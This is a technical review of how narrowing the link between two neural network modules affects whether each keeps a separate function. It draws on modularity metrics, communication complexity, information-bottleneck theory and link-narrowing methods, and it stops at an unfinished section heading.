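# Bottleneck width between neural network modules and whether each module keeps its own function

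## Modules, links and what it means for functions to stay separate

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve to produce its activity, which is sent to other units. In a recurrent network, some connections form loops, so a unit's activity at one time step depends on activity elsewhere in the network one step earlier. Training sets the weights but doesn't assign a job to any particular unit. An algorithm compares the network's answer with the correct one, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many thousands of examples.

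The units of a modular network also fall into groups, called modules, with many connections inside each group and few between groups. The designer may fix the modules before training, or an analyst may look for them in a trained network. A link is the set of all connections that carry signals from one module to another, and its width is normally the number of those connections. Width differs from capacity, which is the amount of information, in bits, that a link can carry. A single connection transmits a new graded value at every time step, so even a link of width one may have a capacity well above one bit, though noise and low numerical precision reduce it. People who build modular networks have reason to ask how narrow a link must be for each module to keep its own function, and how much a narrow link impairs the network when the task requires the modules to communicate. The same questions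 matter to neuroscientists who hope to infer function from a wiring diagram.

The smallest network that deserves the name has two modules. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, studied such a pair, and their equation for one module makes it plain where the link sits. With the symbols simplified, the activity h of a module's units at time step t is

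h(t) = tanh( W x + R h(t − 1) + L g(t − 1) + b )

Here x is the module's own input (an image of a handwritten digit), W holds the weights on that input, R holds the weights among the module's own units, and b is a constant for each unit. The fixed curve is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The remaining term is the link, where g is the activity of the other module and L holds the weights from that module's units to this one's. The fraction of possible connections between the modules that are present is written p. It ranges from 0, when every entry of L is zero and the modules are two separate networks, to 1, when each unit connects to every other and the wiring no longer separates the modules. Two modules of 25 units have 25 × 25 = 625 possible connections in each direction, so a single connection each way means p = 0.0016.

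Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections form dense groups. It depends only on the wiring, so one can measure it without running the network. Functional separation means that each module does its own sub-task, a part of the whole task that one module could do alone, and holds little information about the other modules' sub-tasks. Most researchers call this functional specialization. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, distinguish the modularity of a task, which breaks down into sub-tasks, from the modularity of a model, which breaks down into identifiable parts. Functional separation requires both, and the model's parts must match the task's sub-tasks.

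In *Modular Deep Learning*, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) define modularity as the correspondence between strongly interconnected components and the functions they perform. This describes what an engineer hopes for, but it leaves no name for a network that has densely connected groups without matching functions. Such networks exist, according to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), which reports that forcing a network's weights into clusters lowers its accuracy and still leaves modules without a meaningful role in the task.

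### Why anyone wants the functions apart

One attraction of modularity is that damage stays local. Betzel (2020), in *Network neuroscience and the connectomics revolution*, argues that because brain modules are nearly autonomous, a stroke or injury in one impairs the functions it supports and spares the rest. Sumi, Houben and colleagues (2025), in *Modular architecture confers robustness to damage and facilitates recovery*, tested a related idea on rat neurons. They grew the cells on a surface shaped into parallel tracks, so that connections ran mostly along the tracks, and then cut the culture with a scalpel. Spontaneous activity dropped, then returned to its old level within 24 hours. In their simulations, in which connections strengthened or weakened depending on when the cells fired, networks with the track structure recovered faster than networks without it. The tracks had no separate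 functions, so the result supports the idea that modular wiring protects activity in general, but it doesn't show whether one function survives the loss of another.

Engineers care more about changing and reusing parts. When a single network learns several tasks, weight changes that help one can harm another, and training on a new task can erase what the network learned earlier. Separate modules would confine each change to one part of the network. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) cites a 2015 demonstration by Ellefsen and colleagues, in which modular networks learned new tasks while retaining earlier ones better than undivided networks did. For reuse, Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of Guaraní, a South American language with no annotated data for training a grammatical parser. A module trained on Guaraní and a module trained on parsing can be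 combined to parse Guaraní, even though neither was trained on that combination. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) gives some evidence that the right division also helps a network generalize. Networks whose wiring had come to match the parts of their problem handled unfamiliar inputs far better than fully connected ones did, at least when training examples were scarce.

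However, a module can have a separate function without being reused elsewhere. The same survey by Pfeiffer and colleagues reports work by Csordás and colleagues in which ordinary networks tended not to reuse a given sub-network for similar sub-tasks.

A system is also easier to understand when its parts keep separate functions. A post titled *Complex systems* (2011) on the blog Understanding Society uses a mechanical watch as an example. The spring drives a gearwheel at a steady rate and the gearwheel drives the hands, so anyone who counts the ticks knows the time. If the spring's tension also changed the length of the minute hand's step, counting ticks would no longer be enough, and nobody could explain the hands without explaining the spring. Similarly, in a neural network where every part influences every other, no part can be explained without explaining the rest.

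### Four criteria from the study of mind

To define what it means for a module to keep its function, Béna and Goodman borrow four criteria from the philosophy and psychology of mind in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), the final version of their study. The criteria build on Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), as Tim Shallice and Richard Cooper later refined it. Fodor listed nine marks of a mental module, but some, such as speed or a fixed schedule of development in childhood, have little bearing on a trained network.

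The simplest of the four is that a module should perform only a sub-function of the overall function. In the two-module network, each module should recognize one digit rather than compute the whole answer.

A module is domain-specific if it responds to, and operates on, only certain kinds of input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes a domain-specific system as one with a restricted subject matter, such as faces or the grammar of sentences. If a module is specific to its own digit, its activity should change when that digit changes and stay much the same when only the other digit does.

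Separate modifiability, in Béna and Goodman's wording, means that impairing one module should not affect the functioning of another. The human evidence comes largely from brain injury, as when someone loses the ability to recognize faces and little else. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, includes changes other than damage, and counts two processes as modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. In one experiment he describes, people used the side on which a letter or digit appeared to choose a hand, and used whether it was a letter or a digit to decide whether to respond at all. The two processes changed almost independently. An awkward pairing of sides with hands lengthened the choice of hand by 121 milliseconds and the decision to respond by about 3. Making letters and digits harder to tell apart lengthened the decision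 by 43 milliseconds and the choice of hand by 2.5.

Information encapsulation is the criterion most relevant to the link, and Fodor regarded it as more or less essential. An encapsulated system can use only its inputs and its own stored information. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions. The lines still look unequal to a person who has just measured them, because the visual system has no access to what the person knows. The Encyclopedia adds that information a system draws on while it works does not count as input, because otherwise every system would be trivially encapsulated. By the same reasoning, whatever arrives over the link cannot count as part of a module's own input. Any working link therefore partly breaches encapsulation, and the sensible question is how far the breach exceeds what the task requires.

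A module can meet some of the four criteria without meeting all of them. For example, a module that does its own work but also copies its neighbour's result over the link has lost encapsulation, yet damage to either module might leave the other's recognition of its own digit intact. This is one reason researchers use more than one kind of test, such as training a small classifier on a module's activity or silencing the module.

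All four also assume here that a module is a group of units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) challenges that assumption. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for double dissociations, where removing one part of the network harms only the first task and removing another part harms only the second. In networks with tanh activations, removing groups of units produced no dissociation for the pair of tasks they examined (a score of 0.00). When they instead removed patterns of activity spread across many units, the score rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when the patterns did not have to be orthogonal. So functions can stay separate even in a network whose units all appear to serve many functions, which limits what one can conclude from failing to find specialized units. The finding matters less for the question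 about width, because a link joins groups of units, and a designer who narrows it is trying to make functions separate at the boundary between those groups.

### How Q scores the wiring

Functional separation has no agreed measure, but structural modularity has a standard one, called Q. For a given division of a network into groups, Q is the fraction of connections that fall inside groups minus the fraction expected there if the connections were random. Newman (2006), in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why counting the connections between groups is not enough. Putting every unit in one group reduces that count to zero, so a worthless division would get a perfect score. A good division has fewer connections between groups than chance would produce.

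Leicht and Newman (2007), in *Community structure in directed networks*, extended the score to connections that run one way, as they do in a neural network:

Q = (1/M) × the sum, over all pairs i, j in the same module, of [ A(i,j) − out(i) × in(j) / M ]

M is the total number of connections. A(i,j) is 1 if a connection runs from unit i to unit j and 0 if not, out(i) is the number of connections leaving unit i, and in(j) is the number arriving at unit j. The subtracted term is the expected number of connections from i to j in a random network where every unit keeps the same numbers of incoming and outgoing connections.

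For two equal modules the formula collapses to something one can work out by hand. Let each module have n units with every internal connection present, which gives 2n² connections inside modules. The link adds pn² in each direction, or 2pn² in all. The fraction inside is 2n² / (2n² + 2pn²), which is 1 / (1 + p). By chance half of all connections would fall inside a module, since the modules are the same size. Subtracting the half gives

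Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which is the expression Béna and Goodman use. It runs from 0, when every possible connection exists, to 0.5, when there is no link. The ceiling depends on the number of modules: for g equal modules it is 1 − 1/g, so ten modules could reach 0.9, and a Q of 0.45 that is close to the maximum for two modules would be only half of the maximum for ten.

For modules of 25 units, the conversion into connections comes out as follows.

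| Connections in each direction (of 625) | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |
| about 6 | 0.010 | 0.49 |
| about 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| about 110 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 625 | 1 | 0 |

Q barely changes across the very narrow links at the top of this table, where Béna and Goodman found most of the change in functional separation. Going from one connection to six multiplies the width by six but moves Q by only 0.008, less than a fiftieth of its range. At 69 connections Q is still 0.40, which would be considered strong modularity in most discussions of wiring. When p is small, Q is roughly 0.5 − p, so each added connection in each direction lowers it by about 0.0016, whether it is the second connection or the twentieth. There is no reason to think that each added connection affects function equally, since the second doubles the width of the link and the twentieth increases it by only about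 a twentieth.

Another limitation of Q is that it depends on the fraction of possible connections present, not their number. A Q of 0.49 corresponds to about 6 connections each way between modules of 25 units, but about 100 between modules of 100 units, the size used in the 2021 version of the experiment. In this form, Q also ignores weights, so a connection too weak to matter counts the same as one that dominates the unit it reaches. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structural modularity. The number of connections, stated with the module size, is more useful for choosing a link.

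The link's width is hard to choose because the task also depends on the link. In the two-module network, each module sees one digit, and the correct answer is one of the two digits, depending on whether they are both odd, both even, or one of each. Each module therefore needs one bit from the other, which is whether the other digit is odd or even. Without the link, the network cannot reliably decide which digit to report. A wider link carries that bit more easily, but it can also carry the digit itself, or enough of the image to work it out, and a module that receives this much can take over the other's work. Training does not prevent this, because the error depends only on the final answer and not on how the modules divide the work. A link that is too narrow lowers accuracy, but one that is too wide does not raise the error as long as the modules have units to spare.

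## How much information the task makes the modules exchange

Before building the network, a designer can calculate the least information that has to cross the link, because it depends on the task and on which part of the network produces the answer. If the task requires one module to receive everything the other has worked out, no link width will keep that module's function separate. If the task requires much less, a link may be wide enough for the task and still too narrow for one module to take over the other's work.

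Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and identifying one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits. If all ten digits are equally likely, a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) is therefore 1 bit, and identifying the digit takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. A fractional number of bits can be understood as an average. One digit sent alone takes four binary symbols, but three digits sent together take ten, or about 3.33 per digit, because three digits have 1,000 combinations and ten binary symbols have 1,024.

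### Two parties with half the input each

Communication complexity is the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something from inputs they hold separately. *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (Yao, 1979) started the field. In Yao's setting, two people each know one whole number and must jointly determine a yes-or-no fact about the pair. They send each other one bit at a time under an agreed scheme, and Yao studied how few bits such a scheme can use. For example, 1 bit is enough to find out whether the sum of the numbers is odd, because one person can send the parity of their number and the other can then work out the answer.

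This theory assumes that the parties cooperate fully and have unlimited computing power, and it measures a scheme by the number of bits it uses on the worst possible pair of inputs. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, points out that these assumptions make the model useful mainly for proving lower bounds. If such parties need a certain number of bits, two neural modules need at least as many. The modules may use more, because training may never find the most efficient scheme.

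The minimum size of a single one-way message can be found from a table with a row for each possible sender input, a column for each possible receiver input, and the receiver's required output in each cell. Two sender inputs can share a message only if their rows are identical, because otherwise some receiver input would require different outputs for the same message. The minimum number of messages is therefore the number of distinct rows, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits. For the parity of a sum, the sender's ten possible digits produce only two distinct rows, one for even digits and one for odd, so the message needs 1 bit.

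### Choosing a digit by parity

The task that Béna and Goodman gave their two modules is best stated by its equation:

answer = s × D1 + (1 − s) × D2, where s = (D1 + D2) mod 2

The first module sees the digit D1 and the second sees the digit D2. If one digit is odd and the other even, the term s is 1 and the answer is D1. Otherwise, s is 0 and the answer is D2.

The verbal descriptions in both versions of the study reverse the two cases in the equation. In the 2021 text, the network returns the first digit when the parities are the same. The worked example in the 2025 version uses the digits 0 and 3, whose parities differ, and gives 3 as the correct answer, but the equation gives 0. The reversal does not affect the bit count, because it only swaps the roles of the two modules. In the 2025 version the networks learn both rules, because pairs of equal digits would otherwise make one module's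 digit correct more often than the other's.

Each module sends the other its digit's parity, which takes 1 bit in each direction. Both can then compute s, and the module whose digit is correct gives the answer.

The number of bits the modules must exchange depends on who has to end up with the answer. *The communication complexity of functions with large outputs* (Fontes, Laplante and colleagues, 2023) compares arrangements in which the answer must reach one fixed party, either party, both parties or an outside observer. For a yes-or-no question, the choice of arrangement makes little difference, because whoever has the answer can pass it on with one more bit. When the answer is longer, passing it on may take more bits than all the communication before it.

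The answer in the parity-choice task is a digit, so the amount of information exchanged depends on how the modules are arranged. If the second module always had to answer after one message from the first, all ten rows of the table would differ. For example, when the second digit is 7, first digits of 2, 4 and 5 require the answers 2, 4 and 7, so each needs a different message. The message would have to convey the whole first digit, which takes 3.32 bits, and the second module would end up holding both digits.

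The task therefore suits a study of separation only if the modules share the work of answering. Then a link could carry more than 1 bit but less than 3.32, which is enough for the task but too little to convey the other digit reliably. Even the minimum exchange leaks some information about that digit, because a module that has its parity can guess it correctly one time in five instead of one in ten.

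### What the network can do with no link

To judge what a link between the modules contributes, we need to know how well the network could do without it. The baseline below is this report's own calculation from the rules of the task, not a measurement by Béna and Goodman. In their 2021 network, each module has its own readout, and the network's answer comes from the module whose readout contains the largest value. The calculation assumes that each module always recognizes its own digit and gives that digit as its answer, and that no information passes between the modules.

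A rule that always adopts the same module's answer would be right half the time. Comparing confidences works better, because each module's confidence can vary with its own digit. Let a(even) and a(odd) be the first module's confidence when its digit is even and odd, respectively, and let b(even) and b(odd) be the corresponding confidences for the second module.

| First digit | Second digit | Correct answer | Required comparison |
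|---|---|---|---|
| even | odd | first digit | a(even) > b(odd) |
| odd | odd | second digit | b(odd) > a(odd) |
| odd | even | first digit | a(odd) > b(even) |
| even | even | second digit | b(even) > a(even) |

Joined together, the four requirements read

a(even) > b(odd) > a(odd) > b(even) > a(even)

which is impossible, since a(even) would have to be greater than itself. Any three of them can hold. Confidences of 4, 3, 2 and 1, in the order of the chain, satisfy the first three and fail only when both digits are even.

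The 2021 version excludes pairs of equal digits and, to keep the cases balanced, pairs in which the second digit is one more than the first, with 0 following 9. That leaves 80 pairs, 20 for each row of the table, so getting three of the four rows right gives 75% accuracy. This maximum stays the same if each digit, rather than each parity, has its own confidence, because the same circular chain appears among individual digits. The 2025 version keeps equal digits, where either module's answer is correct. A strategy that gives up the even-even row therefore still gets 5 of its 25 pairs right, and if all 100 pairs are equally common, the baseline rises to 80%.

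An accuracy of 75% in the 2021 network is therefore no evidence that the link carries information. Béna and Goodman chose the competing readouts so that the modules would not communicate at that stage. The modules' activity does stay separate, but comparing the readouts still combines a signal that depends on one digit with a signal that depends on the other, which raises accuracy from 50% to 75% without any link.

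The comparison also reduces how much information the link has to carry. The first module can send its parity to the second and always answer with medium confidence. The second module then has both parities, and can answer with high confidence when they match and low confidence when they differ. The network picks the correct digit every time, with 1 bit sent in one direction.

A shared readout is an even wider channel. In some of the 2025 networks, both modules feed the same readout, and if it adds up their scores, the modules can solve this task with no link between them. This works because the correct answer always has the same parity as the first digit. The first module can give 10 points to every digit of that parity and 1 extra point to its own digit, while the second module gives 2 points to its own digit. With the digits 4 and 7, the 4 gets 11 points and the 7 gets 2. With 4 and 8,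 the 8 gets 12 points and the 4 gets 11. The same scoring works for all 100 pairs.

| How the network produces its answer | Least information over the link |
|---|---|
| The second module always answers, after one message | 3.32 bits |
| Each module works out whether to answer | 1 bit in each direction |
| The more confident module answers | 1 bit in one direction |
| A shared readout adds the modules' scores | none |

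This may partly explain why Béna and Goodman found stronger separation with a shared readout. Their own explanations are that a shared readout seems to coordinate the modules, and that when separate readouts compete, one module often takes over the decisions and becomes able to predict both digits. In any case, a count of the bits for a new task should include the readout.

### Adding two digits

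Some tasks allow no separation in the module that answers. One example is adding two digits modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit of the ordinary sum, so 7 and 8 give 5. All ten rows of the table differ, so the message must again carry a whole digit.

No choice of message can hide the other digit from a module that answers correctly, because the module can work it out from the answer. A module that sees a 7 and produces a 5 can subtract 7 from 5, modulo 10, to recover the 8. Narrowing the link hides the other digit only to the extent that it makes the answers less accurate. If the digits are equally likely and the link can carry only two different messages, the answering module can be right at most 20% of the time, and it can identify the other digit exactly as often. With five messages, both figures rise to 50%.

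The module that doesn't answer can still keep its function, because it needs nothing from the other module. To protect both modules, a designer can give the addition to a third part of the network, which is then the only part that receives both digits. A readout that only adds the modules' scores can't serve as this third part. Over all 100 pairs of digits, the total score for the correct answers equals the total for the answers that are one too high, because each module contributes the same set of scores to both totals. If the correct answer always scored higher, its total would be larger. So the third part needs its own layer of units between the modules and the readout.

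Fontes and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which something outside the two parties performs the last step. Each party outputs a string of bits, and the result is a third string with a 1 wherever the two outputs differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Each output alone can be completely random and carry no information about the result. If the task is to find where two inputs differ, each party can output its own input, and the two need not exchange anything.

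### Comparing two images

The minimum also depends on how many errors the designer will accept. If each module sees an image of 784 pixels (28 × 28), each black or white, and the task is to decide whether the images are identical, one module must send all 784 bits to rule out errors, because there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images and every row of the table is different.

Letting the modules reply to each other doesn't reduce the number of bits they need to exchange, by an argument that Roughgarden sets out. If they exchange fewer than 784 bits in total, there must be two different images, X and Y, for which the modules exchange the same messages when both see X as when both see Y. If one module then sees X and the other sees Y, each still sends those messages, so the network wrongly reports a match. If both modules need the result, one more bit brings the total to 785.

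If a rare mistake is tolerable, about 10 bits are enough. The modules share a random list of pixels, chosen in advance, with each pixel having an even chance of being on it. One module counts the white pixels on the list and sends 1 bit for whether the count is odd or even, and the other module compares this with the parity of its own count. The parities always match if the images are identical and differ half the time if they are not. This is because, whatever else is on the list, adding a pixel where the images differ changes the parity of exactly one count, so the parities match either with that pixel or without it, but not both.

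Each further list halves the chance of missing a difference, so k lists leave an error of 2⁻ᵏ, or 1 in 1,024 for ten lists (Nikishkin, 2012, *Amortized communication complexity of an equality predicate*). Without shared random choices, the parties must exchange more bits, but still not many. One party reads its image as one long binary number, divides it by a random prime, and sends the prime and the remainder. For 784 pixels and one error in a thousand, this takes about 48 bits.

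The modules of a trained network can share random choices without communicating, because the designer can build the same lists into both of them before training. The lists then stay fixed, so the errors occur on the same pairs of images every time. The theory assumes unlimited computing power, so it can't be used to predict whether gradient descent would find such a scheme on its own.

The exact and approximate versions have very different implications for separation. The exact version gives one module a complete copy of the other's image, which lets that module do all of the other's work. The approximate version's ten bits are far too few for a copy, but about three times as many as it takes to name a digit. A limit on the number of bits doesn't determine what they carry, so if each module's own sub-task were to recognize the digit in its image, a 10-bit link could carry the other module's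 result instead of the check.

### Keeping what the answer needs

Merging the identical rows of the table gives an example of a minimal sufficient representation, which keeps what the answer needs and drops the rest. *Information Dropout* (Achille and Soatto, 2016) defines this idea for data x, a target y to predict and a representation z of the data. The definition uses mutual information, I(x; z), which is the number of bits by which knowing z reduces the uncertainty about x. The representation is sufficient if I(z; y) = I(x; y), so that it loses nothing useful for predicting y. It is minimal if I(x; z) is as small as sufficiency allows.

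In the parity-choice task, x is the first module's image, z is whatever crosses the link, and y is whether the second module should answer. The whole image is sufficient, and so is the digit (3.32 bits), but the minimal sufficient representation is the parity (1 bit). *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives another test for minimality, which is that a minimal sufficient representation is a function of every other sufficient one. The digit fails this test because it can't be computed from the parity, while the parity can be computed from the digit.

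Applying these definitions to a link requires treating the receiving module's digit, D2, as known, because the module already has it. The parity of D1 alone carries no information about whether the two parities match, but it determines the answer once D2 is known. A designer who left D2 out of the calculation would therefore wrongly conclude that the message was worthless.

The information bottleneck principle, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, allows a trade between the two requirements. In Achille and Soatto's notation, the aim is to make the following sum as small as possible:

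H(y | z) + β × I(x; z)

H(y | z) is the uncertainty about y that remains once z is known, and β is the weight on each bit sent. In the parity example, again taking D2 as given, the loss is 1 for sending nothing, β for sending the parity and 3.32β for sending the whole digit. Sending the parity gives the lowest loss when β is between 0 and 1. Above 1, sending nothing gives the lowest loss, even though the errors remain.

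Real data seldom have an exact minimal sufficient representation. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) treats the information bottleneck principle as a way to find approximate ones, on the grounds that exact ones exist only for very special distributions. According to *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019), the theorem that connects the bottleneck formula to minimal sufficiency holds in full only for discrete quantities. A module's activity is not discrete, even when it represents digits or parities. The bit count is therefore a reliable guide to how much information the task requires, but a much weaker guide to how much a trained link will carry.

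Ordinary training gives little reason to expect the modules to exchange only the minimum information the task requires. *Domain Feature Collapse* holds that supervised training will produce the minimal representation under idealized conditions, but Achille and Soatto stress that the usual classification loss enforces sufficiency without explicitly enforcing minimality. Their view fits the two-module network better, since that network's loss depends only on the final answer. This is equivalent to setting β to zero, so sending the parity, the digit or the entire image adds no penalty. Narrowing the link is one way to discourage surplus information, although it caps the total rather than penalizing each bit.

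## Ways to narrow the link and what each one lets through

A designer who knows that the task needs one bit in each direction still has to build the link from weights and activities. Most ways of narrowing the link don't set the number of bits. The designer can remove connections, make many connections carry the same signal, add noise, restrict messages to a fixed list, or let the modules communicate at fewer time steps.

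### A fixed number of connections

When a link is narrowed by removing connections, nobody knows beforehand which ones would be useful to keep. Two modules of 25 units have 625 possible connections in each direction. Training with all of them and pruning afterwards is a poor solution here, because each module could take over the other's work while the link is still wide. In the preprint of their study, Béna and Goodman instead trained the link with Deep-R, an algorithm that moves connections during training while keeping their number fixed.

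Bellec, Kappel and colleagues (2017) introduced the Deep-R algorithm in *Deep Rewiring*. Every possible connection k has a fixed sign s(k), either +1 or −1, and one adjustable parameter θ(k). If θ(k) is zero or more, the connection is active and its weight is s(k) × θ(k). If θ(k) is negative, the connection is dormant and its weight is zero. In ordinary training a weight can pass through zero and change sign, but under Deep-R the connection becomes dormant instead.

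At each training step, the algorithm updates every active connection:

θ(k) ← θ(k) − η × ∂E/∂θ(k) − ηα + √(2ηT) × ν(k)

The first subtraction is the usual gradient step, where E is the error and η is the learning rate. The second pulls every active connection towards zero by a small constant amount set by α, so connections that do little to reduce the error tend to disappear. The last term is a random walk, where ν(k) is a fresh random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the "temperature" T sets how far it moves the parameter.

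Suppose a connection has θ = 0.02, the learning rate is 0.1, the gradient is 0.3, α is 0.01 and there is no random walk. The new value is 0.02 − 0.03 − 0.001 = −0.011, so the connection becomes dormant. The algorithm then picks dormant connections uniformly at random and activates each with θ = 0 until exactly K connections are active again.

A replacement connection starts with zero weight, so it transmits nothing until an update makes its parameter positive. If the next update makes the parameter negative instead, the algorithm places the connection somewhere else. This delay hardly matters in a large network, but when K is 1, the modules have no working link until a replacement's parameter becomes positive.

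Deep-R works well with very few connections. On handwritten digits, Bellec and colleagues reached 96.3% accuracy with 1% of a network's connections, less than 2 percentage points below the full network. At the lowest connectivities, two pruning methods failed completely on the digits and on a speech task, while Deep-R still produced reasonable networks. But those networks were sparse throughout, so the results don't show how dense modules behave when only the link between them is sparse.

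In theory, the random walk makes the algorithm sample from a range of good networks, so rewiring continues after accuracy has levelled off. It seems dispensable in practice. Béna and Goodman found that removing it changed little, and *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) omits it from its version of Deep-R.

### Many connections carrying one signal

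A link with K connections can carry at most K independent signals at a time, but a link with hundreds of connections may carry only one. The number of independent signals is the rank of the link's weight matrix. In a rank-one link, the weight from unit j of the sending module to unit i of the receiving module is a product of two numbers, m(i) × n(j) / N, where N is the number of units in each module. The receiving unit therefore gets m(i) × S, where

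S = (1/N) × the sum, over all sending units j, of n(j) × g(j)

and g(j) is the activity of unit j. Every receiving unit gets the same number S, scaled by its own m(i). Between modules of 25 units, all 625 connections can be present, so that p = 1 and Q = 0, and still only one number crosses at each time step.

In *Structure of activity in multiregion recurrent neural networks*, Clark and Beiran (2025) model several brain regions joined by such links. They were motivated by evidence that only a small part of the activity in one visual area correlates with activity in the next. They distinguish two kinds of bottleneck. In an anatomical bottleneck, a few intermediary neurons take input from the source region and broadcast the result to the target region. In an effective bottleneck, the regions connect directly, but the connection strengths follow the rank-one pattern. In the simplest case, every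 connection has the same strength, so the target region receives only the average activity of the source.

For two 25-unit modules, one linear intermediary unit needs 25 connections in and 25 out, and it transmits exactly what the 625 direct connections of an effective bottleneck would. A wiring diagram would show the intermediary unit but would make the direct link look as wide as possible, so finding an effective bottleneck requires knowing the weights.

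A rank-one link also transmits activity only to the extent that the activity lines up with the pattern n. Clark and Beiran show that an unrelated pattern adds to S an amount of order 1/√N, which vanishes as the regions become infinitely large. Treating this amount as zero is a good approximation for 10,000 units, where 1/√N is 0.01. For 25 units, 1/√N is 0.2, so a fair amount of unrelated activity gets through. They drew the link weights at random. In a trained network, gradient descent would choose n and could line it up with the parity of the digit or with a pattern that identifies the digit, because the rank limits how many signals cross but not what they represent.

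The modules themselves also affect what crosses the link. In Clark and Beiran's model, a region whose internal activity is too strong becomes worse at passing on signals from elsewhere.

### How much one number can hold

A single noiseless connection could transmit a whole digit in one time step if the sending unit used ten values, −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9, one for each digit. In principle, a noiseless real number can hold unlimited information. In a computer that stores activities as 32-bit numbers, the limit is 32 bits, nearly ten times what a digit needs. A link of width one is therefore narrow only if something else limits how much information it carries.

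Noise is one such thing. Claude Shannon worked out the capacity of a link that adds independent, normally distributed noise to each signal, when the average power of the signal is limited:

capacity per use = ½ × log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

When the signal has 3 times the power of the noise, the link can carry ½ × log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit per time step, enough to tell whether a digit is odd or even. At 100 times the power, it can carry 3.33 bits per time step, just over the 3.32 needed to identify the digit.

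A sender can approach these capacities only with long codes, which spread many messages over many uses of the link so that the errors can be corrected together. Two modules that have to answer after a few time steps can't use such codes. If the sender uses one value for odd and the opposite value for even, the receiver misreads about 4% of the parities at a ratio of 3. If the sender uses ten evenly spaced values, one per digit, the receiver reads the digit correctly about 93% of the time at a ratio of 100. The lack of long codes therefore makes the link somewhat unreliable but does little to hide the digit.

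Adding noise to a link narrows it only if the network can't compensate by making the signal larger. If the noise is added after the link's weights, training can enlarge the weights until the noise no longer matters. Adding it to the sending unit's activity, before the weights, prevents this because the weights then amplify signal and noise alike. Since tanh keeps the activity within ±1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 limits the signal-to-noise power ratio to at most 100, and a standard deviation of 0.58 limits it to about 3.

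Alternatively, the designer can penalize transmitted information, using the trade-off that β controls in the information bottleneck. The sending module produces the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the link transmits a random draw from it. The loss includes a penalty that grows as this distribution departs from the standard normal. A sender that produces the standard normal for every input incurs no penalty and transmits no information, so information gets through only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Unlike Deep-R, this method sets the strength of the penalty and lets training determine how much information the link carries.

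### Messages from a fixed list

Only a discrete code directly sets how many bits the link can carry. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) describe one for neural modules in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*. The link cuts the sender's output, a list of numbers, into G segments and replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned table of C possible segments. This allows C^G possible messages, so the capacity is G × log₂ C bits. The codebook trains along with the rest of the network, and two extra terms in the loss pull the sender's output and the chosen entries towards each other.

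A codebook with two entries and one segment gives a link of exactly 1 bit per use, but a discrete link can also be very wide. Liu and colleagues illustrate one with 15 segments and 30 entries, which comes to 73.6 bits. They report that discrete messages helped several kinds of network generalize to unfamiliar conditions, and they prove that such messages are less sensitive to noise, because small disturbances usually leave the nearest entry unchanged. Neither result shows that the modules kept separate functions.

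The methods can also be combined. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022) draws a noisy signal from a normal distribution and then replaces it with the nearest codebook entry. The codebook limits how much information can pass, and the penalty can keep the amount below that limit.

For one direction between two 25-unit modules, the limits compare as follows.

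| Link | Connections | Most bits per time step |
|---|---|---|
| One connection, no noise, 32-bit numbers | 1 | 32 |
| Rank one, no noise, 32-bit numbers | 625 | 32 |
| One connection, signal-to-noise ratio 100 | 1 | 3.33 |
| One connection, signal-to-noise ratio 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One segment, codebook of 10 | up to 625 | 3.32 |
| One segment, codebook of 2 | up to 625 | 1 |

Neither the number of connections nor the rank predicts the last column. Other units of width, such as the number of slots in a shared workspace that several modules read from and write to, may not predict it either.

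### Fewer time steps

Each of these limits applies to a single time step, so the total information the link can carry grows with the number of steps. Béna and Goodman ran their networks for 2 to 5 steps. A signal sent at one step arrives at the next, so a 5-step run allows four useful messages. Four 1-bit messages are enough to identify any digit. A designer who wants to limit the link to the parity therefore has to count the bits over the whole run or allow communication at only one step.

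With a noisy link, extra steps can also make the same message more reliable. Sending the parity four times and averaging quadruples the signal-to-noise ratio. If the ratio starts at 3, the share of misread parities falls from about 4% to less than 1 in 3,000.

Letting modules communicate at fewer time steps does little to keep them separate if each step already carries too much information. Béna and Goodman varied the step at which communication began, in networks whose modules had separate inputs and a shared readout. When the images stayed the same throughout, separation in densely linked networks collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate, then fell no further. They attribute this to all the information being available from the start, so that one step of communication was enough. When they added fresh noise to the images at every step, each step brought new information about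 the digits, and separation in densely linked networks kept falling. Limiting the number of communication steps should therefore help more when the input unfolds over time, or when each message is already small.

### Why training may leave capacity unused

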